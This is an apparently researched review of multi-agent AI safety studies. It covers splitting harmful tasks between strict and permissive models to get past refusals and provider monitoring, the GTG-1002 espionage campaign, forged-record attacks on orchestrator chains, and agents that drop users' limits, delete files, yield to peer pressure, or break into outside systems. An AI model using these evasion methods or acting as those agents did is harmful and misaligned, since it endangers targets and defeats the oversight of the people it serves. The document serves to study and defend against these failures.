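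The effect was largest for the strictest models. Splitting the task raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers only from 65% to about 80%. The researchers selected questions that strict models refuse and weak models get wrong, so the results do not measure how many harmful tasks are open to this kind of misuse. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the partial questions, so a strict model may still refuse many parts of a split task.

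*Magnet* (2026) likewise found that dividing a harmful goal among separate sessions raised the success rate against some models but not others.

### What a test of one model misses

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether people could misuse it on its own. On the vulnerable-code tasks, Opus would have looked safe because it refused, and Llama 2 70B would have looked fairly safe because it was not capable enough. Both findings would have been correct, but they would not have predicted the 43% success rate when the two models were combined.

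Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in combination with others that an attacker could get. They want developers to repeat the tests after release, since every new model creates new pairs. An unchanged strict model can become more dangerous because another company releases a better model to pair with it.

Such a test could measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Opus improved on Llama 2 70B's best solo result by about 39 percentage points, but on Mixtral's by only 6. The problem with this measure is that almost any useful ability can add something. A model that did nothing except summarise server logs well might help a weaker model attack the server, or just as easily help the server's owner repair it. Jones and colleagues want developers to weigh these benefits against the risks, which requires more than a refusal rate.

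Developers seem to have followed little of this advice. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) found almost no multi-agent tests in the system cards that companies publish with their models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

### GTG-1002: many agents of one provider

The best-known case of attackers splitting a task among AI agents involved a single provider. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated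 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

The attackers' software used Claude as an orchestrator, which divided each attack into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of splitting the tasks from the effect of the false claim.

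Claude agents did both the harmless-looking work and the break-ins here, and as far as Anthropic could tell, no permissive model took over the harmful part. Like the payment agent in the hotel example, the sub-agents lacked information. The orchestrator must have received more of the plan, so the story about defensive testing probably mattered more in its case.

Anderson cites the campaign as evidence that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group, and that Anthropic's monitoring failed once the attackers had divided the work. The monitoring did fail at first, since some of the break-ins succeeded. But Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims. It could do so because all the requests went to its own service.

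The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same method among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

### When the parts go to different providers

If GTG-1002 had divided its work among several companies' models, no company would have had the full record. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it cannot rule out that the group also used other models.

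Even within one service, detection depends on connecting the requests. Brown and colleagues found that a monitor that could see a user's earlier queries scored 0.86 at recognising harmful use, compared with 0.71 for the same model judging one query at a time, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The higher score assumes that the provider can trace all the queries to one user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider cannot tell from its own request records whether someone is combining its model's answers elsewhere. If the other model is open-weight and runs on the user's own computer, no other provider has a record either.

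OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding groups of attackers that appeared to use several models. A later case shows how little one provider may learn about such an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

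The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines. OpenAI does not say which model, if any, did the planning that ChatGPT had refused to do. The user later came back to ChatGPT for help editing the report, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. A more careful user would have had another model edit the report.

Providers can sometimes compare what they know. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that an attacker it had already disrupted was the same one Anthropic had described in a threat report. Both companies had found something suspicious in that case, but a task split between a strict and a permissive model may leave the strict provider with nothing to report. In the vulnerable-code study, for example, Opus's share of the work was 100 ordinary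 programming questions.

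## A careful agent that relies on a weaker agent's report

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the orchestrator must have known more of the plan than its sub-agents did. Sometimes a sub-agent has information that the orchestrator lacks. An orchestrator that sends a sub-agent to read some documents sees only the sub-agent's report, so it may never learn of a warning sign in the documents. Neither agent needs to be permissive for this to happen. Both work for the same principal and try to give it a correct answer, but the sub-agent reads less carefully.

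Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, describe experiments in which a careful orchestrator that relied on a weaker sub-agent's report often failed to catch a forged document. They conclude that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system. The rule for cases in which every agent must agree suggests instead that this arrangement is safe, because the document has to get past both agents and the more careful one should catch it.

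### The forged-record experiment

The experiments use 180 short pieces of fiction, each with a question that has two possible answers. In one, Kessa Lorn designs the Velra compact while Kessa Cole surveys a road, and the question is who designed the compact. The facts are invented, so a model cannot answer from memory.

To answer, a model had to search a folder of records. The basic folder held 12 genuine records and one forgery that supported the wrong answer. The genuine record of the fact was always in the folder, so the right answer was available. Every forgery had the same two warning signs. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry that all the genuine records had.

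The forgeries took three forms: a notice correcting the earlier record, a senior archivist's note claiming that people had misread it, and a set of later sources that repeated the false answer. A combined version put all three into a folder of 35 files.

Wang and Mannby ran the test in two commercial products that write software and search files, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the cheaper sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper sub-agent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The orchestrator either searched the folder itself or had a sub-agent do it. Wang and Mannby counted an error only if the agent answered correctly when the forgery was absent and gave the forger's answer when it was present. The table shows the number of errors in 180 questions.

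| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Opus 5 almost never fell for the combined forgery when it did the reading itself, but it adopted the forgery 42% of the time when Haiku read for it. Wang and Mannby also wrote a simple program in which they could control every step. Orchestrators in that program made no errors in 540 trials when they read the repeated false sources themselves, but made 553 errors in 900 trials when they relied on weaker sub-agents. An attacker could exploit this with only the ability to save a file where an agent will look.

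### Ruling out other explanations

Passing a question through a second agent might garble the answer even if nobody had forged anything. Wang and Mannby tested this by repeating the delegation with a clean folder, and neither product made an error in 180 questions.

Seeing a report instead of the records explains little of the orchestrator's worse performance, because an intermediary that reads carefully adds few errors on this task. An orchestrator with an equally strong sub-agent also sees only a report, and it made at most one error in the two products. In the researchers' own program, such pairs erred 11 times in 540, and six of those errors came from GPT-5.5 paired with itself.

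A third possible cause is the wording of the request. An orchestrator that read the folder itself had to choose between two names, whereas the sub-agent usually received an improvised instruction to summarise the folder. The researchers therefore gave the sub-agent the original question word for word, but they could do this only in their own program, and the paper gives no separate count for it. Vague instructions may explain part of the gap in the commercial products, but they can't explain all of it, because the strong sub-agents also worked from improvised instructions and made few mistakes.

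The researchers also removed the two warning signs from the correction notice, leaving nothing for a careful reader to notice. Delegation then did no further harm. Opus 5 adopted the false answer 175 times when it read the folder itself and 173 times when it delegated, and GPT-5.6 Sol adopted it all 180 times either way.

How a report arrives also affects whether an agent accepts it. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, orchestrators adopted a false report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when the same report came as a message from a fellow agent. Agents seem to trust their own sub-agents' output more. Agents of different principals would normally exchange messages, so they may be somewhat less exposed to this problem, though 46% is still a high rate.

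The effect also appeared in small tests with other kinds of documents. Orchestrators working with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive made no errors in 59 direct trials, but made 32 errors in 60 trials when they delegated. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where a single search command can check a claim.

### What the report leaves out

Claude Code lets researchers read what the sub-agent sent back. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue entry in all 180 trials. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The orchestrator made 21 errors after those 96 reports (22%) and 54 after the other 84 (64%). The overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of report occurred:

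(96/180 × 21/96) + (84/180 × 54/84) = 75/180, or about 42%

If every report had kept the warning and the 22% rate had held, there would have been about 39 errors instead of 75, still far more than the single error Opus 5 made when it saw the record itself. A warning in another agent's summary evidently has less effect than reading the suspicious document directly. Wang and Mannby accept that the orchestrator is "a failing component too".

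This calculation assumes that the missing warning caused the extra errors. But warnings were not randomly assigned to reports, and the questions on which Haiku omitted them may have been harder for other reasons. With the archivist's note, reports that omitted the warning led to errors 13% of the time and reports that kept it 7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 used its tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the combined folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this explanation a hypothesis because delegation changed both the number of turns and what the orchestrator looked at. They haven't run the test that would separate the two, which would keep the delegation and either force or forbid one look at the original record.

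### How far the weakest agent sets the error rate

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than that weak readers cause errors. If the weaker agent alone determined the outcome, the system would make as many errors as the weaker model did by itself. If both agents had to be fooled independently, the system would make at most one error in each row of the first table.

The results lie between these extremes. With the archivist's note, delegation moved Claude Code's error count 90% of the way from the orchestrator's to the weaker model's, and Codex's 76% of the way. With the combined forgery, Claude Code's count moved only 55% of the way, as it made 61 fewer errors than Haiku alone. Opus 5 may have corrected some of Haiku's mistakes, or Haiku may read better when summarising than when choosing. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

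A system and its weak reader can also make similar numbers of errors but on different questions. If the system were just passing on the reader's errors, it would fail on the same questions. Of Claude Code's 20 errors with the archivist's note, only five were on questions that Haiku also got wrong by itself. For Codex, it was 20 of 44. With the combined forgery, 57 of 75 errors overlapped, but Haiku got so many questions wrong that chance alone would produce that much overlap. Only Codex's overlap was larger than chance would easily explain.

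Some of this mismatch is random, since repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time across the whole study. But the weaker model and the system disagreed more often, on 18%, 34% and 54% of the questions in the three cases. The comparison is rough because the 13% pools very different conditions, but the data fit a system that has lost its careful reader better than one that copies its careless reader's answers.

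The orchestrators' near-perfect record is also less general than it looks. Wang and Mannby stress that orchestrators reading for themselves erred only twice in 1,080 trials, but this total covers selected forgeries. The paper also gives results, again out of 180, for other forgeries with the same warning signs.

| Setting and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
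| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | 122 |
| Codex, repeated false sources | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers' own program, combined | 27 | 149 |

Adding these to the 1,080 gives 331 errors in 1,980 direct trials, or about 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted the archivist's note but nearly always accepted the correction notice. So an agent's care, like its safety threshold, varies with the situation, and the orchestrator may itself be a weak link. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that the effect occurs only when a careful reader would catch the forgery and the actual reader doesn't.

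They also forced the delegation by removing the Claude Code orchestrator's tools for reading files and instructing the Codex orchestrator to use a sub-agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend sub-agents for searching many files, but they did not measure how often either product would delegate such a question on its own, or check the original afterwards. Because this is a workshop paper from a small company, Prosaic Intelligence, independent tests of its main claim matter more than usual.

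### Errors without a forger

One such test, *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), involved no attacker. It gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for later approval. For example, a user might ask the agents to prepare a batch of supplier payments for signature but forbid them to issue any. The agents still had the tools to issue the payments.

Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026 a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. To study this kind of failure, they arranged agents in hierarchies where supervisors divided the work and only the workers at the bottom could use tools. Some teams used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, some used the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, and some combined a Sol supervisor with Nano workers. The table gives averages over four hierarchies.

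| Supervisor and workers | User's limit weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Nano and Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol and Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

The mixed team broke the user's limits more than twice as often as the team that used only the weaker model. Assuming that a team is as safe as its weakest agent would therefore have overestimated this team's safety, as it did for the pairs of models that wrote flawed code.

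Each model had a fault that the other arrangements mostly hid. Sol often dropped the user's restriction when it restated the task for its workers. Sol workers usually held back anyway, but Nano workers did not. Nano rarely failed when it saw the user's own words, and a single Nano agent doing the whole task took a forbidden action in only 0.3% of cases. Xu and colleagues did not test a Nano supervisor with Sol workers, which would have helped to separate the two faults. They also used a language model to judge whether a restriction had been lost, though simple rules were enough to detect the forbidden actions.

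Delegating to a sub-agent can make the answer worse even when the sub-agent is as strong as the orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts on the web, such as the publication years of books. Each model either searched the web directly or sent copies of itself to search and received only their final answers. For older facts, accuracy was 77% with or without compulsory delegation. For facts too recent to appear in the models' training data, accuracy averaged 75% without delegation, 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate.

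Some of the losses began with the orchestrator's instructions. When asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly replied 2015 for the song, so the user got a wrong answer. Sub-agents' reports also left out information. When a website refused access, a model working alone could see the refusal and try another site. It still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% when it had to delegate.

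These results qualify Wang and Mannby's conclusion that weakness, rather than delegation, causes the errors. Their clean folder was small and their questions had two possible answers, so an honest handoff could lose little information. On harder searches, delegation alone can lower accuracy by about ten percentage points, although the effect varied a good deal. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth figures, while the weakest model, a small version of Qwen, improved more often than it declined when delegation was compulsory.

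### Which agent becomes the weak link

Wang and Mannby locate the weakness in the cheaper model. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) found that the location of the weakness can change even when every agent uses the same model. They gave harmful requests to groups of agents built with three common software frameworks. In each group, a planner divided the work among sub-agents. Another language model then classified where each request was stopped, if anywhere.

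The table shows their results on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the table leaves out technical errors and cases in which the group overrode an agent's warning.

| Model and framework | Planner stopped it | Sub-agent stopped it | No agent objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Magentic-One | 3.5% | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o, LangGraph | 78.7% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
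| GPT-4o, OpenAI Agents | 87.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Magentic-One | 0% | 81.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, LangGraph | 42.5% | 37.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, OpenAI Agents | 5.5% | 59.1% | 22.8% |

With GPT-4o in LangGraph or OpenAI Agents, the planner made most of the refusals. In Magentic-One, the GPT-4o planner rarely stopped a request, partly because the software had no instruction to halt when the planner declined to make a plan. The software called the sub-agents anyway, and they refused instead. With the smaller Qwen model, sub-agents became more important in all three frameworks. A developer who replaced the sub-agents with cheaper, less careful ones would lose little protection in some of these systems and most of it in others.

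The framework also affects how much of a task a sub-agent can see. Magentic-One sends it single steps, such as opening a page or clicking a button, while LangGraph gives it a larger piece of the task. On a set of harmful tasks involving websites, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this to the small steps, which hide the task's purpose from agents that might otherwise refuse. But LangGraph's planner also stopped far more of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

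Sometimes a sub-agent refused a job and the orchestrator gave it to another sub-agent, which carried it out. This is threshold arbitrage within a single system, because the orchestrator does what a user does when they take a refused request to another model. It was uncommon. Overridden refusals and warnings by sub-agents never made up more than 5% of runs. The models are now old and newer ones may refuse at different points, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

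### Checking against the source

If the deciding agent errs because it never sees the evidence, showing it the evidence should help. Wang and Mannby tested this in a simulated chain of three agents. An attacker tried to talk a worker into a wrong answer, and the worker then reported to an aggregator, which turns other agents' reports into a final answer. Reid and colleagues call the spread of errors through such handoffs "cascading reliability failures".

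Five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases in which the attacker had fooled the worker. The aggregators had seen neither the attack nor the original passage, so they had no good reason to doubt the report, and a careful person would probably have repeated the error too. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the original passage, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were wrong as often as before.

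In a commercial product, milder measures also worked. The system made 15 errors in 40 trials without any defence, three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and one when the researchers warned that the folder might be unreliable. With so few trials, the difference between three and one could easily be due to chance. An orchestrator told to read the record itself made no errors in 40 trials.

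Suspicion probably worked so well because these forgeries had visible faults. Plausible false statements have fewer faults to notice. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 wrong figures into financial reports and asked five models to find them without the source documents. The best model found 87%. Models had particular trouble with sums of money, since a cost figure that is 13% too high can still look plausible. Wang and Mannby do not report testing whether a suspicious system would reject an honest correction.

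The timing of a check also matters. Singh and Pawar passed the figures through four agents that extracted numbers, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. Without checks, 61% of the errors survived to the end. Comparing the final report with the source reduced this only to 58%, but checking at every handoff reduced it to 16%. The first of those checks alone caught 75% of the errors. Once an analyst has turned a wrong cost into a growth rate and a writer has explained the growth, the final report may no longer contain the original number to compare with the source.

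This comparison favours the early checks, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. The models were also small and old. The early checks lowered the rated quality of the reports from 4.4 to 3.9 out of 5, often because an agent removed a wrong figure without supplying the right one. Adding more reviewers at the end would not replace early checks if those reviewers all relied on the same false report. He and Yu (2026) argue formally in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that such a group, whatever its size, may have only one independent witness.

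For limits on what agents may do, the user's original request serves as the source document. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing such limits. In one, a separate program checked each action against the request. In the other, the agents passed a set of permissions down the hierarchy, and each could tighten it but not loosen it. Passing down permissions prevented every forbidden action, but supervisors tightened the permissions so much that up to 54.5% of the necessary steps were blocked. Checking against the request blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary steps and reduced forbidden actions with every model, but did not eliminate them.

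Going back to the source takes away some of the benefit of delegating. An orchestrator uses sub-agents partly to avoid reading everything itself, and a cheaper model can cost a tenth as much for the same amount of text. Asking sub-agents for better reports costs less but is unreliable. When Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report the pages they could not open, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures rose from 35% to 44% under compulsory delegation, but that of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 73% to 64%. As a compromise, the cheaper model could search the whole folder and the orchestrator could open only the one or two records on which the answer depends. In Wang and Mannby's basic folder, the orchestrator would have had to read two of the 13 files.

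## A permissive minority in a group of agents

In the cases so far, a permissive or careless agent affected the outcome by doing work that a strict agent had refused, or by reading on its behalf. The strict agent's threshold did not change, and thresholds are also fixed in the formulas for free choice and unanimity. But agents in a group can often see what their peers accept, and this may make a strict agent more permissive. Even a group in which every agent must agree would then be less safe.

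### Alert monitors and committed dismissers

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested this with groups of 12 agents that checked security alerts. Each agent could escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it as harmless. All the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old open-weight model.

In every round, the software drew 12 random pairs of agents. Both members of a pair judged the same alert without seeing each other's current choice. Each then recorded both choices in a memory that held only its last five encounters, and this memory was the only way one agent could influence another. According to the prompt, an agent would gain 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lose 50 for differing, so the agents had an explicit reason to conform.

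After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced one to six agents with committed dismissers, which dismissed the alert whatever the evidence. In the main runs, the dismissers appeared as senior experts and gave a fixed argument, such as claiming they had checked the access logs. Six dismissers were half the group, so in the strongest version of the test they were not a minority.

The main alert concerned a data transfer to an approved backup company. Everything matched the company's records, although one log line had arrived late. Magistrali and Shani chose a borderline case on purpose, so dismissing this alert was not clearly wrong.

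Being in a group changed the agents' judgement even before any dismisser joined. The model dismissed this alert about 34% of the time alone, but 54% of the time in a group of 12 ordinary agents. It dismissed a second alert, almost identical except that the log line was still missing, 39% of the time alone and 26% of the time in a group. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt moved the solo figures by up to six points, which is too little to explain these differences.

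The table shows how often the remaining ordinary agents dismissed the main alert after the dismissers joined, and what the researchers had forecast from the group's earlier behaviour.

| Agents in group | Committed dismissers | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 12 | 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 12 | 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 12 | 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |
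| 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

Six dismissers shifted the other six agents by 16 percentage points, and two produced about half that shift. Larger groups with the same share of dismissers gave similar results, so the share seems to matter more than the number.

A shift of 16 percentage points can matter a great deal when a single escalation is enough to bring in a human. If 12 ordinary agents each independently dismissed an alert 53% of the time, all of them would dismiss it in 0.05% of cases. Replacing six of them with agents that always dismiss alerts but don't influence the others would raise this to about 2%, because only six agents would still be judging the alert. If the remaining six also became more permissive and dismissed the alert 69% of the time, the figure would be about 11%. Agents that influence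 one another do not decide independently, so the real figures would probably be higher.

### Forecasting the shift from ordinary behaviour

Magistrali and Shani also asked whether a group's ordinary behaviour reveals how far an attacker could move the group. In the first 15 rounds, the agents' memories contained different numbers of dismissals by chance. They used the logs from these rounds to measure *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did. For the alert with the missing log line, *g* was 21% with no remembered dismissals, 27% with two and 49% with four.

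Suppose a group of N agents contains *k* committed dismissers, and the ordinary agents dismiss at a rate *m*. Each ordinary agent has N − 1 possible partners, so the chance that any one remembered choice was a dismissal is

φ = (*k* + (N − *k* − 1)*m*) / (N − 1)

With six dismissers among 12 agents and *m* at 54%, φ is (6 + 5 × 0.54)/11, or 79%. Agents that see so many dismissals dismiss more often themselves, which raises *m* and then φ again. The forecast is the rate at which this process settles:

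*m* = Σ P(*d* dismissals in 5 | φ) · *g*(*d*), summed over *d* = 0 to 5

where P is the binomial probability, which treats the five memories as independent. For the main alert with six dismissers, the rate settles at 72%.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for two, four and five dismissers before those runs, and all three were within one point of the results. They had allowed an error of up to five points, a standard that a constant guess of 65% would also have met. They had also used earlier attacks to help choose the type of model, but not to set its numbers. In later runs the forecast was consistently too high, by about three points under attack. It did worse on the alert with the missing log line, where six dismissers moved the group 7 to 11 points further than the formula predicted. An operator could therefore use ordinary logs to learn that a group is easily swayed, but shouldn't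 rely on the exact figure.

### Explicit rules and visible reasons

The group had much less influence when a rule determined the decision. In another scenario, a written policy forbade the agents to dismiss any alert with a missing audit record. Ordinary groups broke this rule in about 1.1% of decisions. The rate stayed at 1.1% with six dismissers that gave no reasons, but rose to 4.9% with six that argued for dismissal. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite research with a similar pattern, in which agents revised their choices when their own confidence was low and their peers seemed sure.

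One possible defence is to let agents read one another's reasons as well as their choices. Magistrali and Shani tried this on the alert with the missing log line. With reasons hidden, three dismissers raised the ordinary agents' dismissal rate from 26% to 47%. With reasons visible, the rate barely changed, going from 43% to 41%. But visible reasons made the agents dismiss far more often even without the dismissers, so the group with the defence ended only six points below the group without it.

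In a stricter test with the main alert and six dismissers, the researchers continued each run twice from the same point, once with the dismissers and once without. They also tried replacing the ordinary agents' reasons with random words of the same length.

| Reasons the agents could read | Dismissal without attack | Dismissal with attack | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 |
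| Real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 |

Real reasons made the agents less responsive to the dismissers but more inclined to dismiss the alert regardless of them. The random words produced the lowest dismissal rates, so a small model's response to a longer prompt may have little to do with the quality of the reasons in it. Each version was run only six times, and the alert had no correct answer to judge the results against.

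### Recovery

The researchers studied recovery after capture, which they defined as at least three quarters of the ordinary agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. They then replaced the six dismissers with fresh agents, turned them into ordinary agents with memories of the takeover, or removed them, with four runs of each version. Average dismissal returned to between 52% and 55%, close to its level before the attack, and every group fell below the three-quarters level within nine rounds.

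All four groups that had lost their dismissers without replacement temporarily crossed the line again about 50 rounds after the removal. This may have been chance, since groups that had never contained a dismisser also crossed it in one of eight runs in one series and three of eight in another. The researchers also watched the groups with removals for 90 rounds and the others for only 55 or 60, which gave the others less time to cross it.

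A longer attack had no more lasting effect than a short one. After the dismissers were replaced, dismissal settled at 52.9% in groups that had spent five rounds with them and 53.1% in groups that had spent 30. The design probably contributed to this, because each agent remembered only five encounters and had about two per round, so the attack disappeared from its memory within a few rounds. Agents that keep notes for months might recover more slowly.

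Magistrali and Shani could not repeat the group experiment with other models. For nearly every alert, the versions of Qwen, Phi and Gemma that they screened either almost always dismissed it or almost never did, which left no suitable borderline case. Their main result therefore comes from one weak model that was told to agree with its partners.

### Teammates who change their minds

A stronger model also followed its peers when nothing in its instructions rewarded agreement. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at Check Point, the security company where Laurmaa works. The experiment tested one agent, built on an unnamed frontier model, in a simulated finance team. The agent had to complete a report, but its instructions prohibited access to the folder that held a file it needed. It could comply only by reporting the problem and asking for help.

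Before each step, the agent read a shared board with messages from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the messages, so they could repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing. They also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half the runs. The starting rate differed between series, so each result in the table has its own baseline.

| What the teammates did | Violations at baseline | Violations after the messages |
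|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that breaking the rule would cost less | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One reversed its position | 33% | 48% |
| Four reversed their positions | 44% | 74% |
| Eight reversed their positions | 44% | 98% |

In the last three rows, the teammates first agreed to obey the rule. They later wrote that they had reconsidered and opened the file, but gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to follow. This influenced the agent far more than open persuasion, which made it defend the rule. It told one teammate that the rule was "categorical". Even one reversal among ten teammates raised violations by 15 points. When eight reversed, the two that had not did little to restrain the agent.

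Laurmaa suggests that an agent may treat a reversal as a sign of new information, whereas it can recognise open argument as pressure. In that case, the agent may have lowered its estimate of the risk without changing its threshold, because several colleagues that knew the rule had apparently found a reason to open the folder. This inference would be sensible if the colleagues had judged independently, but not if each had copied the one before. Laurmaa does not describe a test in which teammates opened the folder from the start, without first promising to obey, which would help to show whether the change of mind matters.

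The two experiments had conflicting results on whether argument works. Persuasion backfired in Check Point's experiment, but in Magistrali and Shani's test of an explicit rule, only the dismissers that argued had any effect. The models and tasks differed, and differences in the arguments may also help explain the conflict. The dismissers claimed to have examined the evidence, while two of Check Point's three approaches gave the agent a reason to break a rule that still applied. The third approach fits this explanation less well, because it claimed that the restriction no longer applied.

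After at least one reversal, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never mentioned a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and otherwise cited an unverified message saying the restriction had ended. A company that reads only the agent's log would therefore miss the influence of the agent's teammates, so Laurmaa recommends recording every message an agent receives before it acts.

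Laurmaa also recommends access controls outside the model. This is reasonable advice, because such controls hold whatever an agent's teammates persuade it to do. Check Point sells software of this kind and promotes it at the end of the article. That commercial interest is a stronger reason to want an independent replication of the 98% result than to doubt the advice. The result comes from one model, in a scenario that the researchers had tuned to leave the model undecided.

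### "Peers doing it"

A message from one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that peer influence also occurs outside such experiments. In the message, which OpenAI published in August, the agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Anderson thinks that the group made its members' behaviour worse, but warns that it is unclear by how much. The agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used their peers' actions to justify what they were inclined to do anyway. This might also explain why no agent is known to have reported the others or tried to stop them. The agent that wrote the message gave two reasons, and nobody can tell whether it would have stopped if its peers had.

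According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as sub-agents helped make them defer to one another. If so, agents may be willing to follow a group partly because of the training that makes them useful in teams. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to reduce, but he adds that researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in practice.

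In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed six agents for two weeks in February 2026, in a setting between a controlled experiment and real use. The agents had their own email accounts, files and chat channels, and 20 researchers interacted with them and tried to make them misbehave. The team looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often each kind occurs.

In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He later added invented holidays with special instructions, including a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied.

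Ash also sent the link to another agent and explained the document, although the researcher had not told it to and the constitution contained no such instruction. This gave the researcher a possible way to control an agent he had not approached. Shapira and colleagues do not describe the second agent acting on the document, so the case shows how a bad rule can spread but not that the recipient adopted it.

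Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted an attack together. A researcher pretending to be their owner wrote to both of them and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both rejected the claim and congratulated each other on spotting the trick. But they had checked the story by asking the owner's chat account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story were true. Their agreement made them more confident without adding any evidence. They were right to reject this message, but they would probably have rejected a real warning too.

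### Influence towards strictness

Neither Check Point nor Magistrali and Shani tested a group with a committed strict minority. But in the alert experiment, agents dismissed the alert with the missing log line less often when they had ordinary peers, so a group could also make its members more cautious.

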